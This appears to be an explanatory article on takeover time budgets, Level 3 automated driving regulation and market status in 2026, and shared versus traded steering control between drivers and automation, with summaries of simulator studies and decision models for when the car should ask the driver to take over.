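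In the driving studies that Tan and Zhang list, people rarely used all of the notice for an exit. With 15 seconds' notice they took over after 2 to 4 seconds on average, with 18 seconds after 4.2, and with 30 seconds after 5.1. The exception was a study by Wörle and colleagues, in which the car made requests with 60, 15, 11 and 7 seconds left. Drivers took 18.8 seconds on average, and individual times ranged from 3 to 50. Some people apparently treated the first request as information and waited for a more urgent one.

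### Why recommendations run from 5 to 15 seconds

In the review by Liang and colleagues, the time budgets that researchers recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. A young driver with an empty lane alongside needs less time than an older one in heavy traffic. Researchers also judge success differently. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, while researchers in another looked for a takeover that was both safe and efficient and accepted 10 seconds. Researchers often choose 7 seconds for distracted drivers, although in some studies drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic after that long.

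The same driver needs more notice at higher speeds. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. The driver in the earlier example, who took 3 of the 7 seconds to respond, had to brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop from 130 km/h, but would need only 2.8 m/s² from 80 km/h. If 3 m/s² is the hardest braking a driver should need, a similar formula to the one for planned exits, with 3 seconds in place of 10, gives a time budget of 6.7 seconds at 80 km/h and 9 seconds at 130 km/h. A rule fixed in seconds is therefore either longer than necessary at low speed or too short at high speed, and a rule fixed in metres is worse in the same way.

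A takeover request can come too early. At 130 km/h, a request 30 seconds ahead comes more than a kilometre before the hazard, so the driver looks up and sees an open road. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers can mistake such a request for a false alarm, which becomes dangerous if they decide not to respond. A driver who has put down a book for nothing several times may also respond more slowly when a takeover is needed.

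Regulation 157 also makes very long notice awkward, because the signal must escalate within 4 seconds and stay escalated until the driver takes over or the car starts to stop. A request 60 seconds before an exit could mean almost a minute of insistent warnings. Holländer and Pfleging, whose study Tan and Zhang include in their list, used a gentler visual message 60 seconds before the exit and made the actual request less than 10 seconds before it. On average, drivers took over 2.8 seconds after the request. The early message can name the exit and give the distance, so drivers know why the road ahead looks normal.

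### Where Level 3 stands in late 2026

Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. But each country must change its traffic law before drivers may use such a system. In April 2026, the market analyst S&P Global found that only a few had done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

The carmakers that moved first have pulled back:

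- **Mercedes-Benz** was the only company to offer Level 3 in the United States, where its Drive Pilot worked below 40 mph on certain motorways. In Germany it reached 95 km/h. The company halted the programme, as TimesLIVE reported in a Reuters article of February 2026, though a spokesperson said an upgraded system would follow in a few years.
- **BMW** is dropping its Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series this year. Joachim Post, its head of development, said in March that demand was too low for Level 3 to make a profit.
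- **Stellantis** shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, before selling it.

Mercedes-Benz has since turned to supervised driving. In November 2026, Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reported that the company had come to "regret" rushing Level 3, which customers did not want at the time. Its new Level 2 system, which still requires drivers to watch the road, will let Americans take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph on some motorways from spring 2027 (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

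Other carmakers, by contrast, plan to introduce Level 3. Ford plans to offer it as an option on affordable electric cars from 2028. General Motors has announced it for the Cadillac Escalade IQ by the same year, on 600,000 miles of mapped roads, and Honda was aiming for mass production after 2027. *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports these plans from the same Reuters analysis. According to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026), GM added in October that petrol-powered full-size SUVs and light pickups would come next, followed by crossovers, but gave no date for them.

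In 2025 China gave conditional permits to two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from BAIC. On 4 August 2026 its industry ministry published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries but not automated parking (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). The automation must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive person. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver can take over. Manufacturers must tell buyers what the system can't do and when the driver's role changes. Independent laboratories will check manufacturers' claims on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre in Beijing, expects Level 3 to reach large numbers of cars between the second half of 2026 and 2027.

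In June 2026, a UN committee adopted Regulation 185, a broader regulation for automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It requires automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), and has support from China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A related draft, *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), would give carmakers a second route to market by exempting lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new rules.

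### Is handing back control workable?

TimesLIVE reported that some executives and experts, whom it did not name, consider it unworkable or unsafe to pass control back and forth between car and driver. John Krafcik, one of the critics it quoted by name, used to run the robotaxi company Waymo and now sits on the board of the carmaker Rivian. He said that companies and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". His criticism is about value rather than safety, so it could apply even to a perfectly safe system.

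Most of the reasons for the retreat are also commercial. According to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, developing a motorway Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Buyers in Germany paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that, until recently, worked only on approved motorways, in good weather and at up to 60 km/h. Liability adds to the cost. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable while Level 3 is active, but a law-journal article cited by TimesLIVE describes the question as murky. Either way, a company takes on a risk that stays mostly with the driver at Level 2.

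In these reports, none of the three companies is said to have withdrawn because drivers failed to take over. S&P Global concludes that the early systems work technically but can't pay for themselves. Safety still played an indirect part. Manufacturers limited the systems to low speeds and a narrow range of conditions partly because they would have to answer for crashes, and those limits made the systems unattractive to buyers.

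Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people work with automation, have criticised SAE International's definition of Level 3 on safety grounds. The definition lets the driver stop watching the road but relies on them to take over when the car asks. A driver who is present, awake and willing may still need more time than the car can give. The definition sets no exact notice period and doesn't require the car to be able to stop itself everywhere, so a car could meet it and still be left with nobody in control if the driver is slow to respond.

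Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says the car must detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver is ready. He estimates that this takes at least 6 seconds and probably much longer. At 130 km/h, the car would travel at least 217 metres in that time while handling a situation it has just identified as too difficult for it. Smith would prefer Level 4 automation that works in enough conditions to be useful.

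Manufacturers reply mainly by pointing to the benefit. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, told Reuters that the company could "start saving them time immediately", and do so affordably. This reply addresses Krafcik's objection better than Smith's, since it doesn't cover what happens when a driver is slow to take over.

Regulation 157 addresses it by requiring the car to check that the driver is available and to stop itself if nobody responds. This would have covered the three slow drivers on the Volvo track. It protects less well against a hazard the car never detects, because the car then doesn't ask the driver to take over. A car that stops in its own lane on a motorway can also endanger the traffic behind it. Better fallback manoeuvres would reduce that danger. But a car that could always reach a safe stopping place without help, anywhere within its operating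 limits, would no longer need a driver as its fallback and would be a Level 4 car by SAE's definitions.

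## Driver and automation steer together

Even when a takeover request comes early, the car eventually stops steering and a driver who was doing something else has to start. Haptic shared control avoids this handover by having the driver and the automation steer together throughout. A motor turns the steering wheel as the automation directs, and a driver who disagrees can override it by pushing harder.

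David Abbink of Delft University of Technology worked with Mulder, Boer and others to develop this approach for cars. He defends it in a published debate, *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). He argues that as long as drivers are responsible for the automation's failures, they must be able to step in at any second, and someone who has only been watching is badly prepared for that. Such drivers may lose track of the traffic, get out of practice, or trust the car too much. Others find the automation annoying and switch it off when it would have helped.

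Abbink blames these problems on traded control rather than on automation itself. A driver who constantly feels the automation steering learns where it is weak, and already has both hands on the wheel when it fails. He argues that traded control works in airliners because trained pilots fly in pairs, follow checklists and usually have far more time to react than a driver.

Engineers often compare shared steering to riding a horse. Marcano and colleagues describe a rider who feels what the horse is doing through the reins, holds them tight for direct control and loosens them to leave more to the horse.

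### Two torques on one wheel

A torque is a turning force, measured in newton metres (Nm). In his master's thesis, supervised by Abbink and Petermeijer, van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, adds up the torques on the steering wheel like this:

T_d + T_a = Jθ″ + Bθ′ + Kθ

- T_d is the driver's torque and T_a the automation's.
- θ is the angle of the wheel, θ′ the speed at which it turns and θ″ its acceleration.
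- J, B and K are the wheel's inertia, damping and stiffness, which together resist the turning.

When the wheel is held still at an angle θ, only Kθ remains on the right side of the equation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stiffness K is 0.1 Nm per degree and a bend requires 20 degrees of steering. Holding the wheel there takes 2 Nm. If the automation supplies 1.5 Nm, the driver adds 0.5 Nm. If the automation fails and its torque drops to zero, the wheel starts to pull back towards the centre. The driver feels this at once and has to supply the full 2 Nm. If the automation wrongly applies 1.5 Nm in the opposite direction, the driver needs 3.5 Nm to stay on the road.

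Van Dintel's controller has four settings that determine how much the automation contributes:

- **The reference path** is the line that the automation steers along.
- **Strength** is the share of the necessary steering torque that the automation supplies. At 0% the driver steers alone, and at 100% the car steers itself.
- **Feedback** determines how hard the automation corrects when the car strays from the path.
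- **Authority** works like a spring that stiffens the wheel, so that a driver who wants to depart from the path must push harder.

Some systems also change the automation's authority from moment to moment. Marcano and colleagues describe controllers that increase this authority when a collision is close, when the car is about to cross a lane line or when the driver's condition requires it. They compare this to a parent who teaches a child to ride a bicycle and grips harder when the child wobbles. With an ordinary steering column, the driver can still override the automation by pushing hard enough on the wheel, but the designer of a steer-by-wire car can give the automation final control.

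### How hard the automation should push

A weak torque lets the car drift, and a strong one annoys the driver. Park, Han and Lee (2018), in *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective*, tested where the balance lies. Eighteen people aged 23 to 29 drove a simulator at about 70 km/h on a straight motorway with a lane-keeping system. Its torque grew with the distance from the lane centre that the car would reach one second later. The researchers set the torque for a car leaving its lane at 1, 2 or 3 Nm. Participants first tried out each setting and then drove with it while typing on a phone. They rated each one from 0 to 100:

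| | 1 Nm | 2 Nm | 3 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in lane position (standard deviation) | 0.44 m | 0.36 m | 0.26 m |
| Feeling of disturbance | 18.0 | 33.0 | 50.8 |
| Satisfaction | 27.4 | 57.1 | 50.8 |

The strongest torque kept the car steadiest, but many participants felt it interfered with their driving. Trust was lowest at 1 Nm and didn't differ reliably between 2 and 3 Nm. The researchers fitted a curve to the satisfaction ratings and estimated the best torque at about 2.3 Nm, with the system starting to act when the predicted distance from the lane centre reaches 27 cm.

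The experimenters tested nothing above 3 Nm because earlier studies had found that drivers struggled to override stronger torques. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, overriding 3 Nm takes a pull of about 16 newtons at the rim. UN Regulation 171 allows an override force of up to 50 newtons, about three times as much, so a Level 2 car could meet the rule and still be unpleasant to correct. The participants were young, though, and the road was straight. They never had to override the system to avoid an obstacle, when even 2 Nm in the wrong direction could matter.

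### Fading the automation out

Shared control can also serve as a bridge between automated and manual driving. The simplest version uses the weighted sum from the beginning, in which λ is the automation's share of authority and 1 − λ the driver's. To fade the automation out, the car lowers λ from 1 to 0 over a few seconds. Suppose a driver comes out of automated driving and steers 20 degrees to the left around an obstacle, while the automation holds the wheel straight. With these invented numbers and a steady fade over 4 seconds, the car responds as follows:

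| Time since the driver began to steer | λ | Steering the car carries out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 | 0° |
| 1 second | 0.75 | 5° |
| 2 seconds | 0.5 | 10° |
| 3 seconds | 0.25 | 15° |
| 4 seconds | 0 | 20° |

Fading out the automation's steering slowly softens the jerky steering of a driver who has just looked up, but it also hinders a driver who is making a correct, urgent maneuver. The automation therefore has to give up control quickly in an emergency, or steer the same way as the driver.

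With an ordinary steering column, the car lowers the motor's torque instead of λ. In an experiment that van Dintel summarises, Kondo, Wada and Sonoda reduced the torque steadily once the driver began to steer. Drivers kept a steadier course than when the automation switched off at the request, but they did no better than when it stayed on until they acted and then switched off all at once. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the automation on until the driver is ready, which traded control can also do.

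Van Dintel's own experiment used a different method. Thirty people played Angry Birds on a screen in a moving simulator that drove itself at 100 km/h along a three-lane motorway. When a stationary vehicle appeared in their lane, the car prompted them to take over, with a time budget of 5 or 7 seconds. Each participant completed one trial with traded control and one with shared control, each with 10 takeovers. Under traded control, the automation released control completely as soon as the driver braked or applied more than 2 Nm of torque to the wheel. Under shared control, it dropped to a weaker level and then helped the driver change lanes, following a path that always took 4 seconds.

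| | Traded, 5 s | Shared, 5 s | Traded, 7 s | Shared, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 195 | 150 | 105 | 150 |
| Average takeover time | 2.07 s | 1.98 s | 2.55 s | 2.69 s |
| Collisions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The takeover counts are uneven because a fault delayed 45 of the requests under traded control, so drivers who should have had 7 seconds got 5. Shared control made the lane changes steadier and gentler, and drivers steered off a collision course earlier, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle. Van Dintel attributes this to the fixed path, which takes 4 seconds to change lanes. A driver who has 5 seconds and needs 2 to react has 3 left, so the car reaches the obstacle before the automation has finished guiding it through the lane change. The driver and the motor also pushed against each other harder in the urgent takeovers.

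The collisions are only weak evidence for shared control. There were just five, and in each the driver failed to respond to the request in time. The two systems behaved identically until the driver acted.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) divided authority equally between driver and automation in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. They recorded an experienced driver on a simulated city road and used the recording as the automation. After a takeover request, the car averaged the participant's steering and pedal inputs with the recorded ones, so λ stayed at 0.5. This is blending without haptics, since participants could notice the automation's inputs only from how the car moved. The 32 participants watched the road during automated driving. The vehicle ahead braked hard one second after the request in ordinary cases and at the same moment as the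 request in urgent ones.

In both cases, the minimum time to collision was longer with shared control than when drivers took over alone. In the urgent case, it was more than 0.2 seconds longer for 26 drivers, about the same for five and shorter for one. Several drivers still crashed with shared control. Drivers tended to brake later with it, perhaps because they expected help.

The one driver who did worse with help braked sooner than without it, but ineffectively, and reported a much higher mental workload. Zhou and colleagues conclude that overload explains poor results and that training could prevent it, but one person is weak evidence for this. A simpler possibility is that even a driver who brakes correctly controls only half the braking and depends on the recording for the rest.

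### Correcting the car without switching it off

Drivers may put up with poor automated driving if switching the automation off is a nuisance. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues tested this at Stanford University with 40 adults in a simulator. For half of them, the car weaved within its lane four times, for 10 seconds each time. Ten of these drivers could intervene only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. The other ten could also grip the wheel, correct the car and let go, after which the automation resumed.

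Nine of the ten participants who could grip the wheel intervened at least once, compared with five of the ten who had only the button. Four of those five grabbed the wheel first, although nobody had told them it might work. A second experiment repeated the imperfect drive with 40 high-school students and older people. The students intervened as often as the adults had, but the older people intervened far less often.

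Mok and colleagues interpret this as a desire for shared control, but their car never combined the driver's steering torque with the automation's. A driver who held the wheel for half a second got full control until they let go, so the system was a very convenient form of traded control. The experiment therefore shows that drivers correct a car more readily when doing so takes little effort, whether or not they feel the automation through the wheel.

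*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and traded control when the automation failed without warning. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual-reality headset and drove on a two-way country road. The car kept to 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic, and participants could only steer. Each completed four drives with shared control and four with traded control. In every drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist at some point, and only the driver could prevent a collision. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque and gradually resumed once the driver had relaxed for a second.

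Drivers reacted sooner with shared control than with traded control, needed a lower peak force, and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction times was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but part of it may come from how reaction time was measured. With shared control, the measurement ended when the driver and automation began to push against each other, which can happen when a driver just holds the wheel still. With traded control, it ended when the driver took authority.

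After each drive, participants rated how much in control they had felt. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. One explanation is complacency, in which drivers who feel in control relax and react late. The researchers doubt this, because shared control produced both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. Yet their analysis accounted for the difference between the two modes, so complacency could still operate within each. They also suggest that a late reaction demands a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in charge. Under either explanation, a driver's feeling of control is poor evidence that the driver will react in time.

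Also as expected, the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less participants felt that the car understood them. The car was following a pre-recorded path and had no actual understanding of the driver, so careful tuning alone may make a car feel cooperative.

Each drive lasted less than two minutes, and the researchers had warned the drivers that the automation might miss things. The experiment therefore can't show whether shared control keeps people alert over an hour of uneventful driving, which is the main benefit its supporters claim.

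### Abbink against de Winter

Joost de Winter, Abbink's colleague and co-author, believes traded control will save more lives. The two argued the question in front of their students over ten years before de Winter and colleagues published the debate.

De Winter objects that shared control helps very little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 cm from the lane centre when steering alone and 7.4 cm with haptic support. Automation can keep to its lane more accurately than people can, so accuracy is not a reason to involve the driver.

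Abbink replies that the small gains in accuracy make shared control worth using, but that its main value appears when the automation fails. He cites an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation stopped working without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those with traded control left it.

De Winter considers that an extreme case, because the sensors have to fail completely at the worst possible place, with a driver who doesn't understand their duties. He adds that investigators examine serious crashes and engineers then remove the faults. Abbink points to nearly 400 crashes involving automated driving technology that carmakers reported in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022. Without the distance those cars had driven, however, the count can't show whether they crashed more often than other cars.

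Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues simulated a car that had to steer around a pedestrian. When the automation worked as intended and steered alone, with the steering wheel disconnected, it always avoided the pedestrian. Under shared control, some drivers still hit the pedestrian because the car depended partly on their steering. De Winter assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in 1%. Per 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions when the automation steers alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

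Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because automatic emergency braking acts in the last second or so, faster than a person could, and nobody relies on it for ordinary driving. De Winter answers that Abbink is protecting his claim by excluding the cases that contradict it. But the calculation leaves out cases where the automation does nothing, such as when its sensors miss a pedestrian. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested automation that did nothing, and found that traded control then led to more collisions than shared control.

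Shared control also has drawbacks that de Winter thinks its supporters play down. If the automation starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, the two push against each other. When the driver steers the same way as the automation, its torque may be too faint to feel, and the driver can't tell whether the system is on. Drivers may also use the extra support to go faster. In one experiment they averaged 113.3 km/h with it and 105.7 km/h without.

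Abbink accepts the point about speed but considers it a design problem. The same experiment backs his view, since drivers no longer sped up when the support weakened above a certain speed. He expects the automation to deal with conflicts by learning from the driver's corrections and adjusting its path. De Winter replies that no car will ever predict a driver's intentions perfectly, so some conflicts will remain.

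Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, notes that imperfect automation annoys people whether control is shared or traded. He and colleagues had tested both on a track, using a car that passed too close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over and had to do all the steering, while drivers with shared control corrected the car against some resistance. The drivers preferred shared control. Petermeijer also rejects de Winter's argument that automation must be safer because human error causes nearly all accidents. He argues that the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so their errors will dominate the statistics as long as the car works as designed.

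His own proposal depends on the time budget. On a simple road where the car can detect its limits in advance, it can request a takeover early, drivers make few mistakes, and traded control works well. Where trouble can arise at any moment, shared control is better because a driver already at the wheel can respond faster. In the most complex traffic, such as a busy city centre, people may have to drive without automation. He offers this as a hypothesis, since few experiments have compared traded and shared control using the same automation.

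Abbink and de Winter may disagree less than their exchange suggests. Abbink says traded control is the best solution once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to accept responsibility while it is on. That leaves them disagreeing about Level 2 and how soon cars will move beyond it. In 2022 de Winter cited Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, since halted, as a sign of fast progress.

### Why it does not suit someone reading a book

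Shared control requires the driver to hold the wheel, watch the road and judge every force the motor applies to the wheel. Abbink acknowledges that the driver "cannot let go of the vehicle controls" or do anything else meanwhile. He adds that drivers shouldn't do either under traded control. That is true at Level 2, so shared control there takes away no freedom the driver was permitted.

Keeping their hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee that drivers are attentive, though. Petermeijer warns that long use could leave drivers physically engaged but inattentive, and he finds little evidence that shared control prevents this. Park and colleagues suspect that drivers who trusted the lane-keeping system would focus more on their phones, bringing back the inattention that shared control is meant to prevent.

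At Level 3, the driver is allowed to read. A driver holding a book in both hands can't feel the steering motor's torque. With one hand on the wheel, they might feel the car turn left, but they would have to look up to find out whether it was avoiding a lorry or making a mistake. They can share control only after putting the book down, looking at the road and taking hold of the wheel, which takes up most of the takeover time. Shared control therefore doesn't remove this delay, though it can steady the manoeuvre that follows.

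## The car weighs the driver's reaction time before asking

Shared steering doesn't shorten the time a driver needs to put down a book and look at the road. But a car could estimate that time before deciding whether to involve the driver. If the driver would probably take over in time, the car would ask them to. Otherwise it would brake, stop or steer around the hazard by itself.

UN Regulation 157 already includes a crude version of this idea by requiring the car to check that the driver is available. Two signs, such as a blink and a touch on the controls, are enough to pass, and every driver who passes gets the same 10 seconds to take over. A blink shows that the driver is awake, but not whether they will be steering in three seconds or eight.

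### What a late takeover costs

Asking a driver who can't respond in time can be worse than not asking, because the car keeps travelling towards the hazard while it waits. A car braking at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres to stop from 130 km/h, and another 108 metres if it first waits 3 seconds for a driver who does nothing. Drivers with very little time also tend to overreact, according to the review by Liang and colleagues. Someone who looks up with 2 seconds left might swerve into an occupied lane and override a car that was already braking correctly.

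A fixed notice period also gives tired drivers the same time to take over as alert ones. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that gave both groups 5 seconds. The tired drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing.

In principle, a car that observes its driver should do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can ignore useless observations and give every driver the same notice. This holds only if the designers know how accurate the car's estimates are. Checking whether the driver can respond before asking is also arguably fairer, because a takeover request makes the driver responsible, and it is hard to justify passing responsibility to someone who probably can't act on it.

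### Authority under time pressure

Toshiyuki Inagaki, who later criticised the definition of Level 3, studied the problem in aviation. In *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions* (2000), he considered an engine warning during the take-off run. Up to a speed known as V1, the pilot can still stop on the runway. Above it, the aircraft has to take off. If the warning comes well before V1, the pilot has time to judge whether it is genuine. If it comes just before, the aircraft may pass V1 while the pilot is still deciding, and braking could then take it off the end of the runway.

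Inagaki compared the expected losses and concluded that neither the pilot nor the automation should have the final say in every case. For a decision with time t left, his reasoning amounts to this rule:

the person decides if E[loss | person decides, t] ≤ E[loss | automation decides, t]

The person's expected loss rises as t shrinks, because they are more likely to respond too late. The automation needs almost no time, so its expected loss depends mainly on how accurate its decisions are. The automation should therefore decide when t is below some threshold, which is higher when the person is slow or the automation is accurate. In 2012, Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan used probability theory to defend machines that take authority for themselves when a person fails to act.

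*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) deals with a person who may answer too late or not at all. The researchers built software assistants for themselves and their colleagues at the University of Southern California. An assistant had to decide, for example, whether to postpone a meeting when its user was running late. The user knew best but might not reply while the other attendees waited.

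The assistant can ask the user and take the decision back if no answer has come by time τ. The expected value of this plan can be written as

EU(τ) = ∫₀^τ f(t)·[Q_p − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(τ)]·[Q_m − W(τ)]

- f(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and F(τ) is the probability of an answer by time τ.
- Q_p is the quality of the person's decision and Q_m that of the machine's.
- W(t) is the cost of having waited until time t.

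Differentiating with respect to τ shows when to stop waiting. The assistant should wait as long as

[f(τ) / (1 − F(τ))] × (Q_p − Q_m) > W′(τ)

The fraction is the rate at which answers arrive at time τ if none has come before. Multiplying it by the advantage of the person's decision over the machine's gives the benefit of waiting a moment longer. The right side is the loss from waiting that moment. In a car, this loss jumps at the last point where the car can still stop, so the car should wait no longer than that.

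Scerri and colleagues also let the assistant gain time by announcing that the meeting would start late, and then ask again. Each delay has to carry a penalty, because an earlier version of the software once postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A car gains time by slowing down. Roadworks 200 metres ahead are 5.5 seconds away at 130 km/h and 9 seconds away at 80 km/h.

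### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a driver's takeover time follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.4 seconds and a standard deviation of the logarithm of 0.5. Suppose also that a late takeover has a loss of 100, the car stopping on its own has a loss of 5, and a timely takeover has no loss. If p is the probability that the takeover comes too late, asking the driver has an expected loss of 100p, so the car should ask only if p is below 5%.

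With a time budget B and a manoeuvre that needs m seconds, the probability is

p = 1 − Φ( ln[(B − m) / 2.4] / 0.5 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Time budget | Time the manoeuvre needs | Chance of a late takeover | Expected cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0 s | 15% | 15 | The car stops itself |
| 7 s | 0 s | 1.6% | 1.6 | The car asks |
| 7 s | 2 s | 7% | 7 | The car stops itself |

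In the first two rows, the driver's first deliberate input counts as the end of the problem. In the third, the driver still needs 2 seconds after that to change lanes, which reverses the decision. With these numbers, the driver must have at least 5.5 seconds to react, so the time budget must be at least 7.5 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car would have to recognise the roadworks from 269 metres away.

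The decision also depends on the driver and the place. With 5 seconds to react, a driver with a median takeover time of 1.8 seconds is late 2% of the time, so the car should ask them to take over. A driver absorbed in a film, with a median of 3.6 seconds, is late 26% of the time, so the car shouldn't ask. If stopping in a tunnel carries a penalty of 20 instead of 5, the car should accept up to a 20% risk that the driver is late, and should ask even with the 4-second budget in the first row.

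The car can also ask the driver to take over and stop itself if the driver hasn't done so in time, an option these calculations leave out. To stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s², it has to start braking when the hazard is 4.5 seconds away. With a 7-second budget it can wait 2.5 seconds, by which time 53% of drivers will have taken over with more than enough time left to change lanes. The car stops itself for the other 47%, so the expected loss is about 2.4, compared with 7 for relying on the driver and 5 for stopping at once. With a 4-second budget the car can't wait, because it has to brake immediately at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time.

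Zu, Cai and Li (2026), in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, state a simpler rule for automated lane changes. They add up the driver's reaction time, the time to take hold of the controls and the time to steady the car:

T_total = T₁ + T₂ + T₃

T_budget = (distance to the hazard − minimum safe distance) / speed

If T_budget is at least T_total, the car can issue its request in stages. If not, it warns the driver more urgently while starting to brake or steer to safety. This test covers the whole takeover, including the part after the driver's first input, but it uses a single value for each time and ignores how much the times vary. For the invented driver above and a 2-second manoeuvre, the typical total is 4.4 seconds. A car with a 4.5-second budget would pass the test, but 47% of takeovers would be too late.

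Zu and colleagues tested their lane-change system only in simulation and say that driver takeover was not an objective. Their table of validation results still contains placeholders where the error figures should be. The paper is therefore useful as a statement of the rule, but it gives no evidence that the rule works with real drivers.

### Adaptive time budgets

In 2017, Marberger and colleagues proposed measuring a driver's availability as the time the car can offer minus the time the driver needs. The same comparison can determine when to ask. With an adaptive time budget, the car predicts how long this driver will need to take over, adds a preset buffer and issues the request that far ahead.

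The buffer also has to allow for errors in the prediction. To estimate its size, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times found in earlier studies from the time budgets those studies had recommended. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 312 metres in that time. A car whose sensors reach only 200 metres ahead would have to travel at 83 km/h or less to give the driver that much time.

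These averages come from different roads, tasks and definitions of success, so 6 seconds may not be right for a particular driver. But they show that most of a recommended time budget is for what happens after the driver's first input. A perfect prediction of takeover time would therefore determine less than a third of it.

Liang and colleagues (2025) studied the buffer directly, with 57 participants in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have reached crashed vehicles in its lane. The participants then had to overtake those vehicles. Each did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre and a memory task at three levels of difficulty. In the hardest version, they pressed a button when a blue box appeared where it had been two steps earlier. After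 each takeover, they said how much more or less time they would have liked.

No participants crashed, but in denser traffic they braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk. A harder memory task also reduced the minimum time to collision and made people less satisfied, but it didn't reliably change how hard they braked or steered. Takeovers went best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the first deliberate input, with little further improvement from 5 to 6 seconds.

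Most participants wanted more than 7 seconds. A straight line fitted the median preferences well:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

A driver who needs 2 seconds to take over would like 7.9 seconds in total, and one who needs 5 seconds would like 10.4, so the preferred buffer hardly changes, from 5.9 to 5.4 seconds. The researchers turned this into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The rule's time budgets were on average 13% closer to what participants wanted than a fixed 7 seconds.

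The evidence for the 5-to-6-second buffer is weaker than it looks because every driver had the same 7 seconds, and only those who reacted within 1 to 2 seconds had that buffer. They may have done well because they were quick or because the traffic was light, so a slow driver given the same buffer might not do as well. To isolate the buffer's effect, an experiment would have to vary the buffer independently of the driver's reaction time. Li and colleagues came closer to this by offering buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. All their participants managed the takeover, and they liked 4 seconds best.

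The fixed notice used for comparison was also easy to beat. Participants mostly wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed notice of 8 or 9 seconds would have been a harder test. The comparison seems to use takeover times that the researchers had already measured, whereas a real car would have to predict them. No participant experienced an adaptive budget. The rule can even give a slower driver less notice, since a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds and one with 3.1 seconds gets 8.40.

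### Predicting takeover time

The car has to predict takeover time before it asks the driver to take over, while the driver is still reading or watching a film. The review by Liang and colleagues found 23 factors that influence takeover time and compared the signals a car could use to predict it. Cameras and sensors that record gaze, posture and hand position give the most dependable predictions and are fast enough to use in cars. Information about the traffic and the automation helps predictions stay accurate in new situations. Heart rate and skin conductance may reveal mental states that cameras miss, but they are noisy and differ between people, so the review treats them as optional.

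DeepTake, a neural network that combines several of these signals, predicts whether a driver will take over, how soon and how well, with reported accuracies between 83% and 96%. Du and colleagues used gaze, heart rate, skin conductance, traffic density and the time budget to separate good takeovers from poor ones, and were right 84% of the time.

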